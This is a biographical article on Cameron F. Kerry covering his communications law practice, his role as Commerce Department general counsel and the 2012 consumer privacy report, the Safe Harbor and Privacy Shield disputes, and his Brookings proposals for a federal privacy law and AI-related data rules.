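# Cameron F. Kerry: legal career, government service and policy work

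## Legal practice and political work before 2009

Cameron F. Kerry (born 1950) is an American lawyer and policy researcher. He practised communications law and litigation for 30 years, then served as general counsel of the US Department of Commerce from 2009 to 2013 and briefly as its acting secretary. Since December 2013 he has been a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, where he writes on privacy law, data flows between countries and cooperation on AI policy. He did much of his political work for the campaigns of his older brother, John Kerry, the former senator and 2004 Democratic presidential nominee.

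The fullest account of Kerry's career before 2009 is the questionnaire he completed for his confirmation as general counsel. The U.S. Congress printed it, with his résumé, in the record of his April 2009 hearing. Because he wrote it while seeking the post, its dates and client names are more reliable than its descriptions.

| Years | Post |
| --- | --- |
| 1978–79 | Law clerk to Judge Elbert P. Tuttle, US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit |
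| 1979–82 | Associate, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, Washington |
| 1983–2009 | Mintz Levin, Boston: associate, then member from 1987 |
| 1997–2002 | Adjunct professor (part-time), Suffolk University Law School |
| May 2009–September 2013 | General counsel, Department of Commerce |
| 1–26 June 2013 | Acting secretary of commerce |
| December 2013– | Fellow, Brookings Institution |
| 2014–19 | Senior counsel, Sidley Austin |

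For his later posts, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Cameron F. Kerry* profile gives the date of his Senate confirmation, and Brookings' *Cameron F. Kerry* page gives the date his fellowship began. Lawdragon's *Former Commerce GC Joins Sidley Austin* (2014) carries Sidley Austin's announcement of his arrival. MIT Media Lab's *Cameron Kerry* page says he was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but gives no dates.

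The Department of Commerce's work ranges from trade and the census to weather forecasting and fisheries. Three of its agencies matter most to Kerry's later career. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handles telecommunications and internet policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on measurement and on technical standards, which are agreed specifications for products and processes that companies usually adopt voluntarily. The Patent and Trademark Office grants patents and registers trademarks. The general counsel, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, is the department's chief legal officer. Kerry told the senators that the job meant managing some 400 lawyers in 14 bureaus; the department's later profile of him gave the number of lawyers as over 325.

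### Education and first jobs

Kerry took his Harvard degree in 1972, in general studies with a concentration in American history, and did not start law school until 1975. In between he worked on campaigns, wrote for the *Boston Phoenix* and drove a taxi part-time in Cambridge. At Boston College Law School he was executive editor of the law review, and he graduated in 1978. One of his student notes dealt with *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, a Supreme Court case on the advertising of prescription drug prices, and with how strictly courts should review limits on commercial speech under the First Amendment. (The questionnaire has 1997 as the date of this note, a misprint: volume 18 of the law review is from 1977.)

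He spent the next year in Atlanta clerking for Elbert P. Tuttle, a senior judge on the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. He drafted opinions, wrote memoranda to prepare judges for argument, and worked on a report in *Arizona v. California*, the long Supreme Court dispute over Colorado River water.

In October 1979 he joined Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering in Washington, where he worked on antitrust, communications and First Amendment cases and practised before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone service and cable. He took leave in January 1982 to manage a campaign, and his résumé lists the job as ending that November. He joined Mintz Levin in Boston as an associate in 1983, became a member (partner) in April 1987, and was still there when President Obama chose him for the Commerce Department. From 1997 to 2002 he also taught telecommunications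 law at Suffolk, covering the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the First Amendment rules for broadcasting, cable and telephony.

### Cable franchises

Much of Kerry's regulatory work concerned the overlap between federal and state or local regulation of cable television. The FCC regulates various operational aspects of the service, but an operator must also obtain a franchise from the state or local authority for the area it serves (Congressional Research Service, *The Cable Franchising Authority of State and Local Governments and the Communications*, 2020). Lee (1983), in *Cable Franchising and the First Amendment*, described how cities used this power to extract promises from operators, such as channels set aside for access by others. Cities also charged a yearly franchise fee, usually a share of the operator's revenue.

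A cable company in Baltimore agreed to pay the city a fee of 5 percent of its gross revenues. That formula led to litigation over whether the money a company collects from subscribers to cover the fee counts as revenue. The Fifth Circuit held that it does. An operator that bills a subscriber $100 for service and $5 for the fee therefore owes 5 percent of $105, or $5.25.

The federal government limited these fees because high ones could slow the growth of cable. The D.C. Circuit recounted the history of the limits in *Yakima Valley Cablevision, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). From 1972 the FCC capped the fee at 3 percent of gross revenues, but it would approve a fee between 3 and 5 percent if the operator showed that the fee would not interfere with federal goals and the city showed that its plans for local regulation justified the amount. For twelve years the FCC also settled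 disputes under this rule. In the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984, Congress set a flat ceiling of 5 percent, which is still in the U.S. Code's *Franchise fees* section, and defined "franchise fee" for the first time. The term includes any tax or charge that a government puts on cable operators or subscribers "solely because of their status as such", but not a general tax, unless that tax discriminates unduly against cable.

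The definition matters because a city already charging the maximum fee could otherwise collect more by calling an additional charge a tax. The *Yakima* case concerned a business and occupation tax in two Washington cities, Sunnyside and Grandview, and a Connecticut tax on the gross earnings of cable companies. Millions of dollars depended on whether these taxes counted as franchise fees, but in 1985 the FCC declined to decide. It repealed its own rule, reasoning that Congress had now spelled out the terms, and left franchise-fee disputes to the courts.

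Kerry took the other side in *Franchise Fees Enforcement Under The Cable Act: An FCC Responsibility*, an article he wrote with Frank W. Lloyd. Lloyd was an author of the treatise *Cable Television Law*, for which Kerry wrote the chapter on state and municipal regulation. As the title indicates, the article concluded that the FCC was responsible for enforcing franchise fees. In the questionnaire, Kerry added only that it analysed the Communications Act and the FCC's authority over local fees.

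Cable operators had practical reasons to want the FCC to stay involved. The federal Tax Injunction Act largely keeps federal trial courts from blocking state taxes, so, as the *Yakima* judges noted, state courts alone would probably enforce the fee limit if the FCC withdrew, even though Congress had passed the Cable Act to create a national policy. But the Cable Act also barred federal agencies from regulating the amount of franchise fees except as it provided, and it referred to court action over those fees. In addition, a communications regulator has no special knowledge of whether a local tax discriminates against cable.

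The D.C. Circuit settled the matter in two cases. In *Yakima* it ruled that the FCC had given no reason for applying its new policy to fees that cities had charged before the Act, and sent that part back to the agency. The court considered the policy itself in *ACLU v. FCC* (1987, reproduced on Justia). By then the FCC had partly retreated, accepting that it shared jurisdiction with the courts and saying it would step in where a dispute involved national cable policy and its own expertise. The court upheld this version on the understanding that the FCC had not "totally abdicated" its responsibility and would act if courts began to interpret the limit inconsistently. The outcome matched roughly half of the position Kerry and Lloyd had taken.

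The article's date is uncertain. Kerry dated it 1985 but placed it in volume 39 of the *Federal Communications Law Journal*. Lee dates volume 34 to 1982, and the journal's April 1993 issue belongs to volume 45. At one volume a year, volume 39 would date from about 1987. If so, the article appeared around the time of the second ruling and was not an immediate response to the FCC's withdrawal.

In either case the position suited his clients. Cable companies had asked the courts to make the FCC decide, and Kerry represented the New England cable association from June 1985 until 2006. Time Warner Cable had been a client since 1992 and Comcast since 2002, and both still were when he filled in the form in 2009. The form covered only clients from the previous five years, so the full list over three decades must be longer. Broadcasting & Cable's *Cameron Kerry Nomination* described work for the industry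 on rate regulation, franchising and licences, in federal and state courts and before the FCC. Kerry told the Senate that nothing he had done in the past ten years would have required him to register as a lobbyist, though his work had included policy advocacy before the FCC and regulators in four states.

### Lead paint, pollution and expert witnesses

The other half of his practice was trial work, much of it in toxic torts (lawsuits over injuries from harmful substances). He litigated over lead poisoning, the clean-up of PCBs (a class of industrial chemicals) and insurance coverage for such damage. This work led to his only appearance before Congress before 2009. In June 1986 he accompanied the president of a client, Grant Gear Works, who was testifying to a Senate committee on liability under Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste.

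Cases like these tend to depend on expert testimony. A lead case requires proof of where a child was exposed to lead and that the lead, rather than something else, caused the child's difficulties. Jurors cannot judge this without help, so both sides hire epidemiologists, paediatricians and neuropsychologists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide, before a jury hears such testimony, whether the expert's method is reliable and fits the facts of the case. Relevant factors include whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and how widely specialists accept it. If the judge excludes a side's expert, that side may have no case left to put to the jury.

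In 1996 Kerry and Andrew N. Nathanson published an article on *Commonwealth v. Lanigan*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts adopted the *Daubert* standards. He chaired a conference on the subject in 1997, and in 1999 he wrote about *Kumho Tire*, in which the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty from scientists to other experts. He also published a statistical analysis of verdicts in lead cases, the conference version of which was titled *Playing The Odds in Lead Litigation*.

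He seems to have worked mostly for the defence in these cases. The questionnaire does not list his side in each one, but the Massachusetts Property Insurance Underwriting Association had been his client since 1991, and he spoke at its seminars on lead-poisoning claims in 1992 and 1994. He also held a committee post in the Defense Research Institute, an association of defence lawyers. In other litigation, he represented the plaintiff in a whistleblower case and did court work for photojournalists, for which the National Press Photographers Association cited him in 1990.

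None of the publications he listed is about privacy, the subject he later became known for. The closest is a 1999 piece for *Mass High Tech* on regulators' trouble applying old communications rules to the internet.

### Campaigns

Kerry worked in politics before he began his legal career. He volunteered full-time on a Vietnam War organising project in the summer of 1967 and led the Harvard-Radcliffe Young Democrats in 1970–71. In 1972 he was strategy director of his brother's campaign for Congress. He directed Paul Guzzi's campaign for Massachusetts secretary of state in 1973–74, managed his brother's campaign for lieutenant governor in 1982, and was a senior adviser in all four of his brother's Senate races from 1984 to 2002.

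He was again a senior adviser in the 2004 presidential campaign. He travelled and spoke for the candidate, raised money, co-chaired the campaign's lawyers' group and chaired its advisory committee on the Middle East. He later called his work a "roving advisory role", supported by a small personal staff.

After that election he turned his attention to voting. In 2005 he wrote two opinion pieces on the subject for the *Boston Globe*, organised public support for a federal Count Every Vote Act, and pressed for a Massachusetts law to let people register on election day. That year he also sought the office that Guzzi had run for, which oversees the state's elections, but ended his bid when the incumbent decided to run for re-election. It is unclear how far the bid had got, because his answers to the Senate call him "an active candidate" while the résumé attached to them calls him a "prospective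 candidate".

Kerry co-chaired the Massachusetts Democrats' joint campaign in 2006, when Deval Patrick won the governorship. In 2008 he sat on Obama's national finance committee and spent October and November advising on voter protection in Ohio. His listed contributions for that year include $7,500 to the Obama Victory Fund and $2,300 to Obama for America.

### The case he made to the Senate

The White House announced Kerry's nomination in March 2009, and Roll Call reported it under the headline *Obama Taps Sen. Kerry's Brother for Key Post*. Kerry told the committee that his brother's national campaign had made him a better adviser by giving him practice advising on national issues and talking with people around the country.

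His main argument, however, was that the department's work resembled his own. NTIA was overseeing the switch to digital television and was about to award $4.7 billion in grants for wireless and broadband networks, and he had worked with that industry for 30 years. He saw uses for the same background in NIST's work on standards and in cybersecurity and privacy questions elsewhere in the department. He cited his work with expert witnesses as relevant to the scientific agencies, listing twelve disciplines he had had to deal with, from accountancy to toxicology. His most recent insurance work had involved hurricane models built on data from the National Hurricane Center, which is part of Commerce.

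This argument is persuasive on subject matter but weaker on management. Kerry had never held a post in the federal executive branch. When the committee asked about running a large organisation, he compared the teams he had led in cases and campaigns with the general counsel's direct staff, not with the several hundred lawyers across the department.

Kerry's clients also raised possible conflicts of interest. The cable industry was then lobbying NTIA not to use its broadband grants to pay for new service in places that cable companies already reached. *Broadcasting & Cable* asked in a headline whether his nomination was good for cable. Kerry presented his knowledge of business clients, and of their frustration with government, as a qualification. He disclosed the clients that might pose a conflict and signed an ethics agreement with the department to resolve any conflicts that arose.

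## General counsel and acting secretary of Commerce, 2009–2013

President Obama announced on 19 March 2009 that he intended to nominate Kerry, one of eight nominees listed in the White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2009). The formal nomination followed on 20 April, the Senate Commerce Committee held his hearing the next day, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously on 21 May. The trade journalist Eggerton reported in *Senate Confirms Chopra for CTO* that Kerry was confirmed with several other nominees just before the Memorial Day recess. Lawrence Strickling, Obama's choice to run NTIA, was not confirmed before the recess.

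### A brother on the committee and clients in the industry

John Kerry sat on the committee that had to approve the nomination. He recused himself from the vote but introduced his brother to his colleagues and called him "highly qualified". Eggerton noted in *John Kerry Not Voting On Brother Cameron Kerry's Nomination* that the senator focused on privacy, environmental and other legal work and said little about cable, apart from a reference to teaching communications law. The White House had also listed privacy among the nominee's fields, though Cameron Kerry had listed no publications on it.

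His cable clients posed a harder problem because the industry wanted a say in the rules for NTIA's $4.7 billion in grants, part of a $7.2 billion broadband programme shared with the Department of Agriculture. Broadcasting & Cable reported that the argument was over which areas counted as "unserved". Kyle McSlarrow, who ran the cable companies' trade association, called it a waste to pay for service in areas that already had it when other places had none. Critics of the industry answered that people with slow connections, high prices or a single provider could also need help. The definition would therefore affect whether a competitor could use public money to build in a cable company's territory.

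Kerry answered by citing the ethics agreement he had signed with the department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the Department of Transportation, the Department of Commerce* (2010) omits that agreement but includes the equivalent letter from April Boyd, another Commerce nominee at the same hearing. Boyd promised to stay out of any matter in which her husband's law firm or his clients were parties, unless she had permission. A similar promise from Kerry would have kept him out of a decision on a Comcast grant application, for example, but might not have kept him out of defining "unserved", because no particular company is a party to a general rule, even if every cable operator has an interest in it.

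Senator Maria Cantwell asked Kerry how the department could help foreign governments develop their commercial law, and Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison asked whether he would answer the committee's requests for information. The chairman, Jay Rockefeller, sent three written questions, all on trade.

### The general counsel's work

The general counsel of the Department of Commerce advises the secretary and the heads of the department's agencies, and supervises the agencies' lawyers. Kerry told the committee that the main task was to spot risks before they became legal problems and to keep the department within its legal powers. The department ranked the post third among the secretary's officers. Kerry was also the department's chief ethics officer.

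Sources differ on how many lawyers Kerry oversaw, perhaps because they count different groups. Kerry put the number at about 400 in April 2009, the department put it at over 325 in 2012, and later biographies give more than 400.

### How the 2012 privacy report came about

Federal privacy law in the United States had separate statutes for health records, education, communications, finance and the online data of children under 13, but most personal data on the internet had no comprehensive federal protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, often had to rely on what a company had promised in its own privacy policy, so it had less basis for acting against companies that promised little.

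Kerry co-chaired the Internet Policy Task Force, a group of Commerce agencies with internet expertise. In December 2010 it published a green paper, or discussion document, on commercial privacy, after a public symposium and meetings with companies, advocates, academics and foreign officials. More than 100 of them then sent comments. In March 2011 Strickling, by then running NTIA, told the Senate that the administration wanted a privacy law, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Senate Hearing on Consumer Privacy Highlights Pending Legislation*. Kerry testified on the subject that June.

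A second body, a subcommittee on commercial data privacy, brought in the rest of the government through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates policy across federal agencies. Kerry co-chaired the subcommittee with Christopher Schroeder of the Justice Department. The White House published the final text, *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, on 23 February 2012. Two weeks later, Kerry gave a keynote speech to a conference of privacy professionals.

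It is difficult to say how much of the report was Kerry's work. The department's profile calls him a leader of work on privacy across the government, but departments often describe their own officials this way. Broadcasting & Cable's *White House Presses Hill to Codify Privacy Bill of Rights* offers some outside support, describing him as "a lead exec" in drawing up the rights. But the report grew out of a long process that also involved NTIA, the FTC and the Justice Department, and it appeared as the administration's work.

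### Seven principles

The report centered on a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a list of principles that the administration wanted companies to adopt and Congress to enact. Despite its name, the list had no legal force.

| Principle | What consumers could expect |
| --- | --- |
| Individual control | Choices about what companies collect and how they use it |
| Transparency | Understandable information about privacy and security practices |
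| Respect for context | Uses of data that fit the setting in which they gave it |
| Security | Secure and responsible handling |
| Access and accuracy | A way to see and correct their data |
| Focused collection | Reasonable limits on what companies collect and keep |
| Accountability | Measures to make sure that companies follow the other principles |

Most of this was old. In 1973 a federal advisory report had set out a code of fair information practices for government databases, and later privacy rules in many countries built on it. The largest change was respect for context, which replaced two older rules that required a company to state its purposes when it collected data and then keep to them. One weakness of those rules is that a company can state its purposes very broadly. The new principle added a test of whether a use fits the relationship between the company and its customer.

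One of the report's examples is a mobile game with a "save" function. The company records the unique identifier of each player's phone so that the player can stop and resume later, which fits the player's reason for using the game. Players would not expect the company to pass the same identifiers to others for targeted advertising, so if it does, it should tell them and let them prevent it. A company that thought of this use only after collecting the data could still go ahead, but it would have to give players a more prominent notice and a clearer choice. Under the principle of focused collection, the company should also consider whether it needs the phone's identifier or could use one that is harder to link to other data.

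The principle gave companies considerable discretion. They could infer consent for fraud prevention, for improving a service and for most marketing to their own customers. At least at first, they also had to judge for themselves what their customers would expect.

### Voluntary codes and a law behind them

The administration wanted these general principles to be spelled out in codes of conduct rather than through ordinary FTC regulation. NTIA would bring together companies, consumer groups, academics and officials to write a code for a particular market, such as mobile apps. It would run the meetings and help the parties compromise, but it would not impose its own view. Companies could choose whether to adopt a code, but if a company publicly adopted one and then broke it, the FTC could treat this as a deceptive practice under its existing powers.

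Congress would then let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the seven principles directly, even against companies that had made no promises. It would also let the FTC approve codes as safe harbours, protecting companies that followed an approved code from enforcement under the new law.

The two halves of the plan depended on each other. A law would give companies a strong reason to help write a code and sign it, because otherwise they would have to guess what "respect for context" required. Without one, they could ignore the process, though the administration offered weaker incentives to take part, namely consumer trust and the FTC's favourable view of companies that kept to a code. The administration conceded in a footnote that industry had produced few codes on its own, which was why the government was offering to convene the talks.

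### Objections in the Senate

Kerry defended the plan before the Senate Commerce Committee on 9 May 2012. The committee's transcript, *The Need for Privacy Protections* (2013), contains objections from both directions.

Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, doubted that a law was needed. He argued that companies already competed on privacy and that a customer who distrusted one could easily switch to another. He said data collection paid for free services such as Gmail and Facebook, and he knew of no detailed study weighing the costs of new privacy rules against the benefits. The FTC had also just reached settlements with Google, Facebook and MySpace under its existing powers. Toomey asked the law's supporters to show what market failure it would correct.

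Kerry replied that there were two: even sophisticated consumers could not understand and control what companies collected about them, and this ignorance let careless or dishonest companies exploit the trust that better ones had earned. His written testimony cited research by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimating that an average user would need about 250 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policies of the websites they visited.

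This is a good answer to the argument about switching, since people cannot leave a company over practices they do not know about, but it does not address the cost to free services. In his testimony, Kerry argued that trust has economic value and cited surveys in which most adults said they avoided companies that did not protect their privacy. Such survey answers are weak evidence of what people do.

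Rockefeller made the opposite criticism. He praised the administration's efforts but said that self-regulation was "inherently one-sided" and that consumers' rights always seemed to lose to industry's needs. Privacy advocates similarly worried that companies could send more lawyers to more meetings about the codes than consumer groups could, and could refuse to sign anything they disliked. The administration replied that the meetings would be open to groups with limited resources and that a law would set a minimum standard for all companies, though Congress would have to pass that law first.

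Industry was divided over privacy legislation. *Broadcasting & Cable* reported that companies applauded the voluntary codes but not the proposed legislation. Kerry told the senators that many businesses, including large technology companies, supported a basic privacy law, and his testimony quoted Hewlett-Packard's view that "consumers want it, we believe companies need it". Companies that sold services abroad had a particular reason to support such a law, because foreign customers and regulators asked them what protection American law gave.

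John Kerry was on the committee for this hearing too, and chaired the subcommittee responsible for the subject. He and John McCain had introduced their own privacy bill more than a year earlier, with similar principles and a safe harbour for companies that followed codes. Cameron Kerry told the committee that he had asked a working group to turn the administration's plan into legislative language.

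### The codes and the 2015 draft bill

NTIA chose mobile apps as its first subject. In July 2013, after a year of meetings, the participants finished a code for short notices telling users what data an app collects and who receives it. The code was much narrower than the seven principles, since it dealt mainly with transparency. A later attempt at a code for facial recognition went worse, in much the way Rockefeller had warned. Nine consumer and privacy groups walked out in June 2015 because industry representatives would not accept that companies should get people's consent before using the technology to identify them.

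The administration did not publish a bill until 27 February 2015, three years after the report and well over a year after Kerry left. The draft followed the 2012 plan, with the seven principles, FTC enforcement and safe harbours for approved codes. Privacy advocates objected that it left companies too much freedom to decide what was reasonable in context. They also objected that it would override state privacy laws, some of which were stronger, and would not let individuals sue over violations. The FTC said the draft did not protect consumers strongly enough. Industry groups complained that it was too broad and vague and would burden new services.

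Congress never passed the legislation. Obama had promised in 2012 to work with Congress to put the principles into law, according to the 2016 New York Times article *Obama's Effort on Consumer Privacy Falls Short, Critics Say*.

The delay probably mattered, although a bill in 2012 would also have faced a divided Congress. Rockefeller had said at the May hearing that senators did not yet agree on what a law should contain, and Toomey did not accept that there should be one. There is little sign that Kerry's argument persuaded anyone who did not already want a law.

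### Patents, cybersecurity and China

At his confirmation hearing, Kerry had named patent reform as one of the issues he would face immediately. Obama signed the America Invents Act on 16 September 2011. Under its best-known change, when two inventors independently come up with the same thing, the patent generally goes to the first to file. This rule covers applications from March 2013 onwards. Under the old law, an inventor who could prove that she had the idea first could win the patent even if the other had applied before her. The change simplified disputes and brought the United States closer to other countries' practice, but critics thought it favoured large companies that could afford to file quickly.

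The Act also gave companies cheaper ways to challenge a patent than going to court. In the first nine months after a grant, anyone could ask the Patent and Trademark Office to review it on almost any legal ground. After that, a challenger could seek a review only on the ground that earlier patents or publications had disclosed the invention or made it obvious. The Act also let the office set its own fees.

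The department's profile calls Kerry a leader of the government's work on patent reform but does not describe what he did. The administration's most visible advocate for the Act was David Kappos, who ran the Patent and Trademark Office. As general counsel, Kerry would have advised on the bill and dealt with other agencies about it, so on current evidence his role appears to have been a supporting one.

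The profile also credits him in general terms with leadership on cybersecurity, and the same caution applies. The Internet Policy Task Force again favoured voluntary codes in its June 2011 green paper on cybersecurity. In February 2013 Obama ordered NIST to work with industry on a voluntary framework for protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids. NIST published the framework a year later, after Kerry had left.

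His work with China is easier to describe because he held named positions. He was the American chair of the US–China Legal Exchange, in which officials from the two countries explain their commercial laws to each other and to businesses, and he co-led a separate dialogue on transparency. By 2012 he had travelled to China several times. In 2009, answering a question from Cantwell on a similar subject, he had said that he looked forward to promoting transparency in other countries' law and in access to their markets. The profile also mentions efforts against transnational bribery. A list of meetings does not show how far any of these talks changed Chinese practice.

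### Acting secretary and the Snowden disclosures

John Bryson resigned as secretary in June 2012, and his deputy, Rebecca Blank, then ran the department as acting secretary. Barnes Richardson's *Cameron Kerry to Serve as Acting Commerce Secretary* (2013) reported that Blank was leaving to become chancellor of the University of Wisconsin in Madison and that the Senate had not yet confirmed Obama's nominee, Penny Pritzker. When Blank left both posts on 31 May 2013, the job of acting secretary passed to Kerry, the department's third-ranking officer.

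Kerry was acting secretary from 1 to 26 June 2013. He served as a caretaker in a department of more than 40,000 people and left few public traces of his tenure. One is a 10 June statement on Richard Gaines, a Massachusetts newspaper reporter who had covered the department's fisheries enforcement and had just died. The Senate confirmed Penny Pritzker as secretary on 25 June by 97 votes to 1, according to ENR's *Senate Approves Pritzker as Commerce Secretary*, and she took office the next day. Kerry returned to being general counsel.

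The most important event for Kerry's work that month began on 5 June, when the *Guardian* started publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The first showed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Verizon customers. The next day the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained foreigners' communications from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

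By 2012, Kerry had spent several years telling foreign audiences that Americans took privacy seriously. He told senators that year that he would cite the Constitution, laws on matters such as health records, and enforcement by the FTC and the states. The administration wanted mutual recognition with other countries, under which each side would accept the other's privacy system as good enough for data to flow between them. It proposed judging systems by whether they had effective enforcement and whether companies could show that they were accountable.

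Both tests concerned companies. The 2012 report expressly excluded government access to privately held data, on the ground that separate constitutional and statutory protections applied. That limit was reasonable for a report on consumer privacy, but it left American negotiators in a weak position in June 2013. A European official could accept everything Kerry said about the FTC and still object that personal data sent to an American company might end up with the NSA. The Commerce Department had no authority over the NSA and could not answer that objection by itself.

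The effect soon reached Safe Harbor, a Commerce Department programme dating from 2000. It allowed American companies to receive personal data from the European Union if they certified to the department that they followed a set of privacy principles. In July 2013 Viviane Reding, the European commissioner for justice, said that Safe Harbor might not be so safe after all and announced a review, which began a dispute that lasted for years. Kerry left the department in September, while the review was still under way.

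## Privacy law and data flows: Brookings, MIT and Sidley Austin

Within a year of leaving the Commerce Department, Kerry held three posts at once. Brookings appointed him a visiting fellow in December 2013, the first to hold a fellowship named after Ann and Andrew Tisch. Brookings' *Cameron F. Kerry, Former Acting Secretary and General Counsel of Commerce* (2013) describes the fellowship as a way to bring in people from government, business, journalism and academia to write about the country's problems. His duties were research and public events, mostly on technology policy.

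In the same month he became a visiting scholar in the MIT Media Lab's Human Dynamics group. Brookings' *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to July 2020, describes the work as research and teaching on data analytics, privacy and public policy. It is unclear when the post ended. Brookings still listed it as current in July 2026, but by November 2026 the MIT Media Lab listed him as a former visiting scholar, without an end date.

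Sidley Austin hired him in September 2014 as senior counsel in its privacy and data security practice. According to the firm's announcement in Lawdragon, he would advise companies on the European Union's coming data protection law and on binding corporate rules, the internal codes that let a multinational send personal data between its own offices. He also spent part of his time at Brookings and MIT. For more than four years, he wrote about privacy policy at a research institute while working for a firm whose clients that policy would affect.

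Kerry left Sidley in February 2019. He told Carson, in *Cam Kerry leaves private practice to work on a federal bill*, that the debate over a federal privacy law had taken off and that his obligations to the firm and its clients kept him from joining it fully. He saw himself as a mediator and cited as a model his work on patent reform at the Commerce Department, where he said he had helped technology and drug companies reach the compromise that cleared the way for the 2011 Act. At Brookings he leads The Privacy Debate, a project on federal legislation that brings together congressional staff, companies and advocates, partly in private roundtables.

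### Data transfers from Europe

European law lets companies send personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data well enough. This finding is called an adequacy decision. Without one, a company needs another legal basis, such as binding corporate rules or standard contract clauses. Safe Harbor rested on an adequacy decision.

Kerry expected the Safe Harbor agreement to survive the European Commission's review. When he joined Sidley, he told Carson in *Cam Kerry's Move to the Other Side of the Table* that the agreement was vital to the world's largest trading relationship and that many of the Commission's concerns already had answers. But in October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, in a case that began with a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The court held that "adequate" protection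 meant protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, and that the Commission had never properly established that American law provided it.

Three months later Kerry and four Sidley colleagues published *Essentially Equivalent*, which compared EU and US privacy law under the court's new test and concluded that American protections met it. They wrote the study on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations, whose members needed the data transfers to continue, so it is best read as advocacy. Its conclusion also depends on whether American surveillance is compared with the demanding rights in the EU's charter or the looser practices of European intelligence services. Kerry took up this problem in a February 2016 article on "the actual EU benchmark for surveillance".

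The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. The following January, Kerry and his Sidley colleague Alan Raul urged the incoming Trump administration to keep Presidential Policy Directive 28, a 2014 Obama order that extended to foreigners some of the limits on surveillance of Americans. They called it a keystone of Privacy Shield. The directive stayed in place, but in July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too, partly because the directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in American courts.

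President Biden issued a stronger order in October 2022 that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from abroad. Based on the order, the Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, for the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. The judges assessed American law as it stood in 2023, before President Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees parts of the system. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice.

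Kerry has argued that a federal privacy law would reassure other countries about American companies, but it would not have met the court's main objection, which was to government surveillance.

### Duties in place of consent

Kerry (2018) made his fullest case for such a law in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today*. He criticised "notice and consent", the system in which a company publishes a privacy policy and treats a user's acceptance as permission, and thought better drafting could not fix it. A privacy policy is legally enforceable and has to cover many uses of data, so a policy simple enough to read leaves things out. Many devices collect data without any request for consent, including street cameras and shop sensors that pick up phone identifiers, and hosts rarely ask guests whether they mind a smart speaker. Even a careful reader cannot tell what a company might infer by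 combining harmless-looking pieces of data.

He also objected that American law protects data according to who holds it. The federal health privacy law covers heart-rate readings from his smart watch if he shares them with his doctor, but not if he sends them to a fitness app.

As a replacement, he returned to the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, above all its principle of respect for context. He conceded that its language on transparency sounded too much like notice and consent, and that attempts at voluntary codes had produced mixed results. He added a "golden rule" that a company handling data about people should put their interests before its own. This resembles a trustee's duty to beneficiaries, though Kerry did not want to import all of trust law.

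Kerry rejected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model. He liked its single set of rules for all personal data, but he thought the regulation was too prescriptive, found its "right to be forgotten" hard to reconcile with the First Amendment, and feared that its limits on reusing data would hold back AI. The regulation had been in force for seven weeks, so his concern about AI was a prediction.

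Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gaps*, turned the argument into draft legislation. His co-authors were John Morris, Caitlin Chin and Nicol Turner Lee, all at Brookings. They proposed two duties for every organisation that handles personal data:

- **Loyalty.** An organisation must adopt reasonable practices that respect privacy, limit its use of data to what is necessary and proportionate or reasonably foreseeable in the context of the relationship, and explain its practices fairly.
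- **Care.** It must not use data in ways that foreseeably cause certain harms, including financial loss, highly offensive intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination.

What counts as reasonable would depend on size and risk, so a corner pharmacy would have to do much less than Google. The authors would have preferred not to require consent at all, but they kept the requirement for a narrow class of sensitive data.

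This is weaker than the golden rule. A company that makes its money from targeted advertising could adopt reasonable practices without putting its users' interests first. The authors expected complaints about the flexibility from businesses, which might want a predictable checklist, and from advocates, who might see a loophole. They answered that uses of data vary too much for a fixed list, and that people could enforce the duties in court.

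### Privacy and AI

In February 2020, Brookings published Kerry's paper *Protecting privacy in an AI-driven world*. A notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Protecting privacy as AI evolves*, quotes his central point that AI raises the analysis of personal information "to new levels of power and speed". The paper also covers discrimination, ethics and human control.

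It is debatable whether these subjects belong in a privacy law. Kerry helped lead a discussion of that question among congressional staff, companies and civil society groups. MacCarthy describes the discussion in *A Thoughtful Discussion of Privacy Issues Raised by AI and Machine Learning*. Participants asked whether privacy was the right way to look at AI, and whether AI raised any new privacy problems.

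Kerry and colleagues answered that discrimination is a privacy issue when it results from the use of personal data. They proposed banning uses of data that break existing anti-discrimination laws and having the FTC refer such cases to the agencies that enforce those laws. The ban would extend to disparate impact, as when a hiring program is not given applicants' race but rejects far more applicants of one race than of another. Before using any algorithm that could significantly affect people, companies with large amounts of data would have to assess it, and they would have to audit its results afterwards. Smaller companies would be exempt from the assessments but not from the ban.

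### The compromise on state laws

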